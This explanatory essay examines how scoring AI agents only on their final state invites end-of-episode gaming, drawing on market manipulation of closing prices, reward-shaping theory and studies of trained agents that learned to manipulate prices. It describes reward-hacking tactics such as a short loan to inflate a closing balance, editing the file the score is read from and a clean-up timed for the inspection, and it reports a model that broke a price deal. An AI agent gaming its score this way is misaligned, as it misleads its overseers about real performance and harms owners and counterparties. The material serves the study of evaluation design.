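# Scoring AI agents on their final state, and gaming at the end of an episode

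## What does it mean to score an agent on its final state?

Final-state scoring grades an AI agent, a program that works on a task through a series of actions, by the situation that exists when the task ends. Trajectory scoring instead grades what happened along the way. Developers use both to train and test agents. Final-state scoring has a long-standing parallel in financial markets, where large sums change hands each day based on one price taken at the end of trading. Traders have repeatedly tried to move that price in the last minutes or seconds before it is taken. An agent checked only at the end of its task may have a similar incentive.

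### A shop, run for a year

Suppose a company puts an agent built on a language model in charge of a small shop for one simulated year. Every morning the agent reads its messages, orders stock, sets prices and pays bills, and a simulator works out what the customers buy. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a similar real test, built by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and the main score is its final money balance. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a language model ran a small business in the physical world.

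An episode is one complete run of the shop, from 1 January to 31 December. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on training agents by trial and error, uses the term for an interaction that ends at a final time step. The horizon is the length of the episode, here 365 days, which the agent may or may not know.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the same subject, supplies the rest of the vocabulary. A state $s_t$ is a complete description of the world at time $t$: for the shop, its cash, its shelves, its unpaid bills and what the customers think of it. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions. A reward $r_t$ is a number that the agent receives at a step, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that raises the total over the episode:

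$$R(\tau) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T$$

Under final-state scoring, that total depends only on $s_T$. In the chess example in McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), the reward at the end of the game is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Under trajectory scoring, the total can depend on any state or action in the run.

The shop's owner could grade the agent on its closing bank balance or on its average monthly performance. If "monthly performance" means the change in cash over the month, both scores rank any two agents the same way, because the average over twelve months is just the closing balance minus the opening balance, divided by twelve. A monthly score differs from the final one only if it counts something the cash balance leaves out, or records transactions on different dates from when the cash moves.

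Monthly performance here means operating profit, which is the month's sales minus the cost of the goods sold and the bills for that month, whether or not the agent has paid them yet. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents keep track of their budgets, uses a similar measure in a business simulation. The reward at every step is operating profit minus penalties for running short of stock or holding too much.

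According to the OpenAI tutorial, when an episode has a fixed number of steps, the value of a state (the total reward an agent can expect from there on) depends on the time as well as on the state. If the episode ends on 31 December, a full stockroom in March can supply months of sales, but on the last evening it is worth only what the scoring rule grants for unsold goods, which may be nothing.

### Prices that count once

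The closing price is the official price of a security, such as a share, at the end of the trading day. Investment funds use it to value what they hold. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and its settlement price determines what it pays. CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, sets daily settlement prices from trading in a short period at the close and uses them to calculate each trader's profit or loss for the day. A few minutes of trading can therefore shift money between people who did not trade during that time.

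An exchange can simply take the last trade. It can also hold a closing auction, which collects orders and executes them together at one price. The glossary of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, records the older name for such a session, a "call". Or the exchange can average over a window. A time-weighted average price (TWAP) gives every moment equal weight, while a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) weights each trade's price $p_i$ by the quantity traded, $q_i$:

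$$\text{VWAP} = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

If a share trades at £100 for the first twenty-nine minutes of a thirty-minute window and at £103 for the last minute, the last trade price is £103, but the time-weighted average price (TWAP) is £100.10. If a fifth of the shares traded in the window change hands in that final minute, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) is £100.60.

A trader holds a derivative that pays £10,000 for every pound on the settlement price. Just before the close, she buys 2,000 shares at an average of £100.25, which lifts the price from £100 to £100.50. By the next morning the price has fallen back to £100, and she sells. She has lost £500 on the shares and gained £5,000 on the derivative. Buying the shares makes sense only because she holds the larger position in the derivative, and only if she gains more on it than she loses on the shares.

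This is marking the close, which people in futures markets often call banging the close. Better Regulation's *Banging the Close* (2011) defines it by the same two parts, a burst of buying or selling in the closing period and a larger position in a derivative that settles on that day's price.

An agent scored on its final state starts with the equivalent of that larger position, which the trader had to acquire, because its score is in effect a contract that pays according to the closing number.

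### Four kinds of late behaviour

End-of-episode gaming is action timed close to scoring that raises the score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. Several things are called this or confused with it, and they need different remedies.

The trader's purchase is most like a transient push, which, unlike a lasting one, changes the measured quantity only briefly. For example, on 30 December the agent borrows £5,000 for three days and pays a £40 fee. The bank balance is much higher on the 31st, but by 3 January the agent has repaid the loan and the owner is £40 poorer than if the agent had done nothing.

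Running down whatever has value only after the episode ends works differently, because the gain lasts. In December the agent orders no stock, cancels the advertising and skips the freezer's annual service. The cash it saves is still in the account in the new year, but the business lacks the stock, advertising and maintenance that the score gave no credit for.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the ending stands for. If the shop really closes on 31 December, selling off the shelves is good management. If the owner means to carry on trading, or wants to know how the agent would run an ongoing business, the score leaves out a cost. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which eight companies compete for 500 days. Yan, Huo and colleagues acknowledge that this horizon gives agents an incentive to avoid late investments. In one run they describe, OpenAI's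 GPT-6 Astra set all its reorder targets to zero from day 491 and bought nothing more. That is sensible play given how the simulation is scored, and it would be odd to call it cheating.

The scoring rule also determines what an agent gains by using up before the episode ends. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money, whereas the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) also counted unsold stock at its wholesale price.

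An agent can tidy up before an inspection. Suppose the owner also visits once, on 31 December, and marks the state of the shop. The agent leaves out-of-date food on the shelves all year, then clears it the evening before the visit. Nothing the owner sees is false, and the shelves may even stay clean. But the owner would be wrong to infer that they were clean for the rest of the year, when customers were buying stale food. If the owner had wanted only a clean shop at handover, the agent would have done what was asked.

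Breaking cooperation in a known last round requires a second party. Suppose the shop and the café next door each pay half of a monthly leaflet that advertises both. If the agent withheld its half in June, the café would end the arrangement and the shop would lose months of cheap advertising. In December there are no later months to lose, so the agent keeps the money, and the café finds out too late to affect the score. If the café also knows that December is the last month, it has the same reason not to pay. Paying in November then can't secure cooperation in December, so neither side has a reason to pay in November, and in theory the same reasoning rules out every payment back to January. Game theorists call this backward induction.

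Agents also break deals for other reasons. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The article does not link the breach to the end of the year.

Only some of these behaviours come from final-state scoring. The loan and the cleared shelves improve the agent's score because the owner looks only once. If the agent were scored on average monthly operating profit, with an inspection every month, the loan would add nothing to its score and the December clean-up would improve only one mark in twelve. Skipping the freezer service and keeping back the leaflet money would still raise December's profit, and the agent would still have reason to do both because it knows that nothing after December counts. Trajectory scoring can weaken that incentive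 by giving December less weight, but the incentive remains as long as the agent knows which month is the last.

### Reward hacking without a date

Reward hacking is the wider category of getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, at any point in the episode. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, calls it the common failure in reinforcement learning for agents. Much of it has nothing to do with deadlines. For example, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a test in which agents run a simulated software company, points to a weakness in earlier designs such as Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the supplier and can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. An agent could exploit this as easily early in the episode as near its end.

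A hack isn't end-of-episode gaming just because the score is taken at the end. If the agent finds on its second day that it can edit the file from which the owner reads the bank balance, it can already fake its final score, about 360 days before the episode ends.

One way to distinguish the two is to tell the agent that scoring has moved to 31 October and change nothing else. If the agent moves its loan to 30 October, the behaviour belongs to the end of the episode. An agent that has been misleading the supplier since February will carry on as before. Harmless habits, such as checking one's work before handing it in, also move with the date, so the test shows only whether a behaviour is tied to the end of the episode, not whether it is objectionable.

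### One check, after the run is over

The question has become practical because so much agent training follows this pattern. In the usual method, as *TRACE* (2026) describes it, the reward comes from an automatic check of the outcome, made only after the run is complete. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) sets out how that single number then shapes the agent. The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

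$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive value makes the actions in that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) criticizes this for giving every step the same credit, whether or not it helped. Suppose one run of the shop closes £5,000 above the rest only because of the loan on 30 December. Training would make the loan more likely, along with every other action the agent took that year.

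A single reward at the end of a run is not always final-state scoring, which depends more on how much of the run the checker examines than on when it gives the reward. *Learning to Act under Noise* allows the automatic checker to examine either the final state or the full trajectory, and a checker that reads the full trajectory could detect the loan.

Outcome-based oversight judges an agent by its results and not by the steps it took, and testing often does the same. An accurate result can still leave out a lot. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes that runs with the same outcome reward may differ in whether recorded evidence supports their intermediate steps. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents manage twenty simulated vending machines for 180 days and ranked them on closing net assets. The winner,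 GPT-6.1 Sol, also had by far the worst pricing. The study estimated that it gave up about 30 yuan of gross profit per machine per day, while no other model gave up more than about 4. The ranking didn't show this, even though no agent was gaming it.

Many of the tasks on which developers train agents offer little scope for a temporary push, because the result, such as a submitted mathematical answer, does not change afterwards. The timing of the check starts to matter when agents control quantities that can change later, such as a bank balance, a market price or the load on a server.

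## When does a last-moment push pay?

A push pays when the extra score is worth more than the push costs, so much depends on how the cost grows with the size of the push. The trader who bought 2,000 shares just before the close lifted the price by 50p, overpaid by 25p a share on average and lost £500. To lift the price by £1, she would have to buy twice as many shares and overpay by twice as much on average, and would lose £2,000. Her cost grows with the square of the push as long as every further share moves the price by the same amount.

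### Six readings instead of one

Suppose a push of size $x$ on one reading takes $x^2$ units of effort, and an agent needs to raise its score by 1. If only the final reading counts, the agent pushes that reading by 1, which takes 1 unit of effort.

Now suppose the owner takes six readings and scores the agent on their average. If each push fades before the next reading, the pushes must add up to 6 to raise the average by 1. The agent can push every reading by 1, at a cost of $6 \times 1^2 = 6$. If it pushes only the last reading, it needs a push of 6, at a cost of $6^2 = 36$.

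An agent can avoid this with a push that lasts. If it makes one push of 1 before the first reading, all six readings rise by 1, and so does the average. It would need a push of the same size if only the final reading counted. Averaging does change when the agent has to push. A lasting push made just before the sixth reading would raise only that reading, so it would again have to be of size 6 to raise the average by 1.

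The cost of a push rises faster than its size, so a patient agent would split a lasting push into several small ones. The table gives the lowest total cost when the agent can push before each of the six readings.

| Share of a push that survives to the next reading | Final reading only | Average of six readings | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 6 times |
| Half | 0.75 | 2.06 | 2.7 times |
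| All | 0.17 | 0.40 | 2.4 times |

Averaging defends against transient pushes but does little against lasting ones. With sixty readings, the effort needed for a transient push rises sixtyfold, while for a lasting push the increase stays below threefold however many readings the owner takes. A lasting push needs somewhat more effort because averaging leaves less time to spread out the work.

In the shop, a three-day loan over New Year's Eve raises one of the twelve month-end balances. Editing the owner's balance file in January raises all twelve, but so does finding a cheaper supplier in January, which is what the owner wants. The average balance therefore doesn't show whether the agent edited the file or found a cheaper supplier.

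The cost per unit of a push doesn't always rise with its size. The shop's loan cost £40 for £5,000, and a loan twice the size might well cost £80. If a push of size $x$ costs $x$, raising the average of six readings by 1 with transient pushes costs 6, whether the agent spreads them out or saves them all for the last reading. That is still six times the cost of raising only the final reading by 1, but averaging no longer discourages the agent from leaving everything to the end. One early push that lasts still costs 1, whether the score is the average or the final reading.

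The shape of the cost also determines whether averaging can stop pushing altogether. Let each point of score be worth $v$ to the agent. If the cost grows with the square of the push, a small enough push is always worth more than it costs. The best push on a single final reading raises it by $v/2$, for a net gain of $v^2/4$. When six readings are averaged, the best push raises each by $v/12$, and the net gain falls to $v^2/24$, which is still positive. If the cost is proportional to the push, the agent pushes either as far as it can or not at all. Pushing a single reading is worthwhile if $v$ is above 1, but a transient push on the average is worthwhile only if $v$ is above 6, so averaging removes the incentive completely when $v$ is between 1 and 6.

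### Pass marks

So far every extra point has been worth the same, but many scores are pass or fail. Suppose passing is worth 4 and the cost of a push is the square of its size. An agent that would otherwise fall short will then close a gap of up to 2 if the score is a single final reading, or up to about 0.8 if it is an average of six readings and pushes are transient. Agents further below the mark, and those already past it, have no reason to push. A pass mark therefore leads a few agents to push hard, instead of encouraging every agent to push a little as a sliding scale does.

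*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract with this kind of payoff. The contract trades on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start, and nothing otherwise. After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. In the roughly 6% of windows where the odds were near even just before the close, the jump was about 3.9 times as large as in the rest.

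A push can also decide a bet that isn't close to even. In the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, a side that the market had given a 90 to 100% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when that trading ran against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over five minutes, a bet can look settled while a determined buyer can still move the price enough to change the result. A longer window gives the price more time to move beyond what a buyer can reverse, and Dai and colleagues found that the late jump was only about 7% at the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts. Polymarket later began settling the five-minute contract on a 60-second average, which cuts the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth, as in the example with six readings.

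Pass marks also give people a reason to shift real work from one period to another. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Suppose the bonus is £1,000 for 100 sales. Two days before the end of the month, a seller with 60 sales has no hope of the bonus and does better to hold new orders back until the 1st, as does a seller who has already reached 100. For a seller with 99, the next sale is worth the whole £1,000. If the company instead paid £10 a sale, the next sale would be worth £10 to every seller on any day of the month.

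Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved a formal version of this. In Holmström's version, the seller makes either one sale or none in each period, and chooses how hard to work knowing everything that has happened so far. Effort has a cost in money, and the seller's attitude to risk doesn't change as she gets richer. Under those assumptions, the employer's best contract pays the same base and the same bonus for a sale in every period. Total pay then depends linearly on total sales, regardless of when they happened, and the seller works equally hard throughout. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this partly to the agent's freedom of action, because an agent with more options can more easily exploit a complicated pay rule.

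This result covers only sales that are not later reversed, so it doesn't show that linear pay prevents gaming in general. The trader's derivative is linear, but she still pushes the price because the push only has to last until the close. Linear pay also doesn't stop an agent from inventing results. Holmström models this with an employer who values only real work but can measure only the sum of real work and manipulation. Raising the rate of pay increases both, so the best rate is lower than it would be if the employer could measure real work alone.

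### A running total can also be a final value

Final-state scoring and trajectory scoring are easy to convert into each other mathematically, so even if averaging blunts a transient push, it doesn't follow that final-state scoring is at fault or that trajectory scoring is the cure. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bolza problem* gives the names for the possible scoring rules in control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time. In a Mayer problem only the final state counts, in a Lagrange problem only a running total, and in a Bolza problem both.

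*Lecture 5. Proof of the maximum principle*, from a course at Lund University, shows how to turn any of them into a Mayer problem. Let $x(t)$ be the state, $u(t)$ the agent's action, $L(x,u)$ the amount scored at each moment, and $\varphi$ the score for the final state. Add one more variable $z$ to the state, which starts at zero and collects the running score:

$$\dot z = L(x,u), \qquad z(0) = 0$$

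The whole score is then $\varphi(x(T)) + z(T)$, which depends only on where the enlarged state stands at the end, time $T$.

For the shop, $z$ is a ledger in which someone enters each day's operating profit. The owner could read only the ledger's total on 31 December, which would be both trajectory scoring and final-state scoring. But the ledger is much harder to push late than the bank balance. If the shop can't earn more than £300 in a day, the agent can add at most £300 to the ledger on the last day, but it can add £5,000 to the bank balance in an afternoon by taking out a loan.

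So whether the score uses the final state matters much less than how far the agent can move the scored quantity in the time left, and what it must give up to do so. A ledger protects the owner only while each entry is capped and old entries stay unchanged. If the agent can record a fake £5,000 sale on New Year's Eve, the ledger is as open to gaming as the balance.

In the continuous-time version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent's effort sets the average speed at which total sales grow, while chance moves the total up and down. The best contract pays a linear function of the final total, so it scores only the final state. It still gives the agent no reason to make a last-moment push, because the agent has no way to make the total jump.

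### Why good plans change near the end

Even an agent with nothing to push will behave differently when it knows the end is near. Economists noticed this while planning the growth of whole economies. In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the best long-run plan to a journey by turnpike (a toll motorway). If the trip is long enough, it is best to drive to the turnpike, stay on it most of the way and leave it only near the destination, even if the destination is some way off the route.

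Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a precise version for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, provided the agent can steer the system to any state. Let $\bar x$ be the best state in which to stay permanently, and $x_T(t)$ the best plan for a run of length $T$. Then, for all sufficiently long runs,

$$\|x_T(t) - \bar x\| \le K\left(e^{-\nu t} + e^{-\nu (T-t)}\right)$$

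where $K$ depends on how far the start and the required finish lie from $\bar x$, and neither $K$ nor $\nu$ depends on the length of the run. The term $e^{-\nu t}$ covers the approach and dies away after the start. The term $e^{-\nu(T-t)}$ is negligible until the end comes close. If $\nu$ is 0.1 per day, it is below 0.05 until about thirty days before the finish, and that holds for a run of one year or of ten. Lengthening the run makes the final phase a smaller share of the whole, but doesn't make it any shorter. For nonlinear systems Trélat and Zuazua have a similar result that holds only locally, so it is safer to treat this as a common pattern than as a law.

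Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, give the example of a fishery. The density of fish, $x$, changes at the rate $x(5 - x - u)$, where $u$ is the rate of fishing and can't exceed 5. The payoff at each moment is $2xu - 2u - x$, which rewards the catch and penalises effort and the standing stock. The best steady state has a density of 2.75, a fishing rate of 2.25 and a payoff of 5.125 per unit of time. Towards the end, the best plan raises the fishing rate to its maximum of 5. At the same density, this raises the payoff to 14.75, nearly three times as much. The stock then falls quickly and the payoff with it, but the run stops before this matters. The shop that orders no stock in December behaves the same way, and here the score is a running total from start to finish.

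In a variant with a different running payoff, Faulwasser and Grüne add a large reward for the fish left at the end. The plan again leaves the steady state, but this time it gives up some of the running payoff to finish with more fish, much as the shop's agent clears its shelves the day before an inspection. In another variant, they require a final density of 3 when the best steady density is 3.64, so the plan has to leave the steady state.

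They trace the departures in the versions without a required final density to a mismatch in value. On the steady path of the original fishery, one more unit of density is worth about 1.27 because it makes later catches possible, but at the end it is worth nothing. A final credit of 1.27 per unit would remove the mismatch, while a much larger credit would produce a plan that leaves too many fish uncaught. The original Vending-Bench makes a rough attempt at the same correction by crediting unsold stock at wholesale price. But a designer who knows the right credit has usually already worked out how the agent should behave.

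### A bonus that survives the last step

Designers sometimes add a credit for the final state without meaning to. An agent that gets no feedback until the end of a long episode learns slowly, so designers often give it extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and ended up riding in circles. Such an agent earns a reward whenever it moves towards the goal and loses nothing when it moves away, so it can keep collecting rewards by circling.

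Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Moving away from the goal now costs as much as moving towards it earned, apart from discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ leaves the best policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, unchanged. They also proved that any other form of bonus can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

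The proof rests on cancellation. Over three steps with $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses are $\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, $\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$ and $\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)$. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is $\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. For an episode of $N$ steps with original return $U$, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the general result as

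$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can affect $\Phi(s_N)$, the potential of the state in which the episode stops, but not $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts there. The bonus is therefore a final-state score unless $\Phi(s_N)$ is the same in every possible ending, for example zero.

Grześ illustrates how harmful this can be with an agent that chooses between two endings from a state whose potential is zero. One ending has a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no real reward. Discounting hardly helps, because the agent still prefers that ending for any $\gamma$ above 10/99.

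His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops. The last step then cancels the bonuses the agent has built up, and the two endings are worth 0 and 100 again. Cancelling only the last bonus wouldn't be enough, because the states just before the end can have the same imbalance. Episodes with a fixed number of steps need particular care because they can stop in any state. A state may keep its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it earlier in the episode, but its potential must be zero if the agent is there when time runs out.

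If the shop's owner, worried about empty shelves, adds a daily bonus equal to the change in the stock's value, the bonuses add up over the year to closing stock minus opening stock. The agent then has a reason to fill the storeroom on 31 December with goods that nobody will buy. Taking the bonus back at the end removes that reason, but it doesn't fix any fault in the original reward. If borrowing on 30 December was the best policy before shaping, it still is after correct shaping.

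### Unravelling from the last round

With one agent, the end of an episode has less effect on steps further from it, but with two agents the effect can spread over the whole run. The shop and the café from the earlier example show how. Each can pay £50 a month towards their shared leaflet, and every £50 spent brings each business £40 of profit before the cost of the leaflet. If both pay, each gains £30. If only the café pays, the shop gains £40 and the café loses £10. If neither pays, neither gains anything.

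Within any single month, then, the shop is £10 better off if it withholds its payment, whatever the café does. It keeps paying because of what it would lose in later months. If the café would respond to a missed payment by never paying again, withholding in June gains the shop £10 but loses it £30 in each of the six remaining months.

When the final month is known, backward induction removes that threat for the whole year. The two businesses end up with no payments, and each loses £360. Scoring them month by month wouldn't help, since the £360 is already a sum of monthly profits.

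Backward induction needs strong assumptions. Both sides must know which round is the last, each must expect the other to reason the same way, and each must expect the other to expect this. If neither knows the last round, the reasoning can't start. Even when people do know it, they often don't follow the reasoning. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of a game with this structure, and the two often cooperated. Backward induction shows what players have an incentive to do more reliably than it predicts what a particular pair will do.

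### When other people expect the push

In all these examples, a push of a given size always moves the reading by the same amount. A market price, however, moves only because other people respond to an order, and they may suspect the motive behind it. In *Future Manipulation With "Cash Settlement"* (1990, final version published in 1992), Kumar and Seppi asked whether manipulation could still be profitable.

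In *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close*, Onur and Reiffen (2018) conclude that a push is profitable only if trading moves the price and the manipulator holds a position whose value depends on the final price. In their two-period model, a trader with no special knowledge first takes a position in a futures contract that pays out in cash according to the spot price, the price of the asset for immediate sale. Later she trades the asset to move that price. Her trades can move it because some traders have inside knowledge of what the asset is worth, and the others can't tell her orders from theirs. When the others see heavy buying, they raise their estimate of the asset's value, and the price rises.

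A trader can also gain from moving the closing price without holding a derivative. Onur and Reiffen describe a different model, by Pierre Hillion and Matti Suominen, in which the motive is to look good. Someone who has sold shares during the day can push the closing price down so that the earlier sales seem well timed. This is closer to a scored agent's situation, because the agent gains from a final reading that someone will use to judge its earlier work.

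Kumar and Seppi found that the uninformed manipulator makes a profit on average, but this profit falls towards zero as more manipulators join. In Dai and colleagues' version of the model, the more often late orders come from a manipulator, the less other traders read into them, and the less they move the price. If nobody manipulated, late orders would be highly informative and a false one would be very profitable. The manipulator therefore pushes only some of the time.

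Who loses from this depends on the model. According to Dai and colleagues, in the original model the loss falls on uninformed traders in the derivative, while prices remain as informative as before. In their own model, the closing price also becomes less informative about the asset's value. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) shows that when several traders hedge with cash-settled contracts and all of them manipulate, they can all end up worse off.

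Replacing cash settlement with delivery of the goods doesn't always prevent manipulation either. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) shows that for any cash-settled contract, one can design a delivery contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner, but that such a contract is easier for large sellers to manipulate.

The limit Kumar and Seppi found on the manipulator's profit exists only because traders learn to give late orders less weight. An automatic checker that reads a bank balance on 31 December makes no such adjustment, so the loan raises the agent's score as much in the thousandth training run as in the first.

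## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning discover it on their own?

In simulated markets, trained agents have learned to manipulate prices for profit without being told to, but they did so throughout the run, not just at the end. The clearest change of behaviour near a deadline comes from simulated robots that could observe the time, in tasks that didn't involve prices.

### Trading at a loss to move an average

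A market simulation from the University of Michigan includes a trader much like the one who bought 2,000 shares to raise the value of her derivative. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) puts eleven traders in a market for a single security. Ten of them have their own reasons to trade and no stake in the benchmark, a reference figure calculated from the market's prices. The eleventh, the manipulator, also holds a contract outside the market that pays 40 for every point on the benchmark. In half of the settings, the contract is reversed, so the manipulator gains when the benchmark falls.

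The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of every trade in a run of 10,000 time steps. Each trade is for one unit, so this is the average trade price. The manipulator can't game this average with a burst of trading at the end, because all the traders arrive at random moments, about 50 times each in a run. Whenever the manipulator arrives, it shifts its price by the same fixed amount in the direction that benefits its contract.

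Shearer and colleagues gave the manipulator a choice of five shifts, from 0 to 5,000, for a security worth about 100,000. They then looked for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. In all six settings, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500. It earned less from its trades than it would have by trading honestly, but more than made up the difference on the contract. Averaging didn't protect the benchmark, partly because the contract was so large, covering four times as many units as the manipulator could hold of the security itself.

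The ten ordinary traders also profited, because the manipulator kept offering them good prices, so they had no reason to avoid it or complain. The losses fell on whoever held the other side of the contract, outside the market.

The 2019 manipulator followed a hand-written rule and chose only the size of the shift. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The manipulator again did worse in the market but better overall, and outsiders on the other side of the benchmark again lost money as a result. An agent can therefore learn how to manipulate a benchmark through training, although in this study its reason to do so still came from the contract the researchers gave it.

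### Buying slowly and selling fast

An agent can also profit from moving a price when it holds no contract at all, if the price responds to trades in the right way. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a market with this weakness to see whether an agent would find it. A run lasts 21 steps, and the agent must start and finish with no shares. If it buys $v_t$ shares at a step (or sells them, when $v_t$ is negative), the price moves permanently by

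$$\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{0.1}$$

where $\theta$ is a small constant. The power of 0.1 makes large orders move the price hardly more than small ones do. Buying one share in each of ten steps raises the price by $10\theta$, but selling all ten in a single step lowers it by only about $1.26\theta$. Each order also gets a slightly worse price the larger it is, at a rate $\kappa$ per share, which limits how much it pays to trade.

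The opportunity depends entirely on that curve. If the price moved in proportion to the order, the expected cash from any plan that ends with no shares would be

$$\left(\frac{\theta}{2} - \kappa\right)\sum_t v_t^2$$

With the values in the study, $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\kappa = 0.0003$, this is negative for every plan except not trading. In real markets, the price response to individual trades does flatten as the trades get larger, but in this model the response is also permanent, so the price never drifts back while the agent builds up its holding.

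The agent's only inputs were its current holding, the step and the price, with no description of how trades affect prices. After 500 training runs (10,500 trading decisions), it had learned to buy for twenty steps and then sell everything in the last step.

The agent sells at the end because the rules require it to finish with no shares, though on a chart the sale might look like a last-moment push. The sale also lowers the price that the agent has spent the whole run raising, and nobody reads the price afterwards. The agent profits from the difference between the prices it paid and the price it received, so the measure of success is a running total of cash.

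An agent can expect more profit from spreading the sale over the last few steps than from leaving it all to the last one. Tsaknaki and colleagues derive a formula for the expected profit from steady buying followed by steady selling. It gives about 0.0010 if the agent sells over the last three or four steps, and about 0.0005 if it sells everything in the last one. The trained agent made about 0.0005.

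They compared it with a trader that had a large advantage. This trader knew the market's equations and had to estimate only their three constants, from 500 or 5,000 practice orders, before calculating its best plan. The table gives the average cash at the end of a run, in units of 0.0001, for three levels of random price movement. The last column is for an optimiser that knew the constants exactly.

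| Random movement per step | Trained agent, 500 runs | Equations known, 500 orders | Equations known, 5,000 orders | Everything known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

With the same amount of data, the trained agent did far better than the trader with the equations. The trader's heavy losses probably come from runs in which it underestimated the cost of trading. An optimiser whose cost estimate is close to zero will trade as much as the rules allow, and the actual cost grows with the square of the order size. With ten times the data, the trader earned more than the agent in the calmest market and roughly broke even in the middle one.

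The noisiest setting matters most for real markets, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the movements of Microsoft's shares in April 2018. In that setting, neither the agent's average of 11 nor the 48 averaged by the optimiser that knew everything is statistically distinguishable from zero. A thousand test runs at a realistic level of noise weren't enough to show that anyone could profit from the weakness. The agent succeeded only in markets at least five times less noisy.

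The reward also gave the agent more help than the phrase "discover on its own" suggests. As the study defines it, with $S_t$ for the price, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

The first term is positive when the agent buys, although buying costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this is why the agent begins by buying, and that it begins by selling if the term's sign is reversed. Both versions make money because the market is symmetrical, so swapping a plan's buys and sells doesn't change its expected cash. The reward therefore pushed the agent in one direction for twenty steps, and the rule about finishing with no shares forced it to reverse. The agent still had to learn how much to trade, and its orders became smaller over training. But the result is weaker evidence of discovery than if the agent's only reward had been its final cash.

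### One final reading, nine rounds of manipulation

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) comes closer to that. Its simulated market has 20,000 small investors who tend to buy when the price has risen over the past five days and sell when it has fallen. One large trader, a small neural network, starts with enough cash to buy a quarter of the available shares. It sees the recent return, its own holding and the day number, among other things. Each run lasts 2,000 trading days.

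The training method was an evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. It tries many versions of the network, keeps what the higher-scoring ones have in common, and varies that to make the next versions. As in reinforcement learning, only a score guides the search, without examples of what to do.

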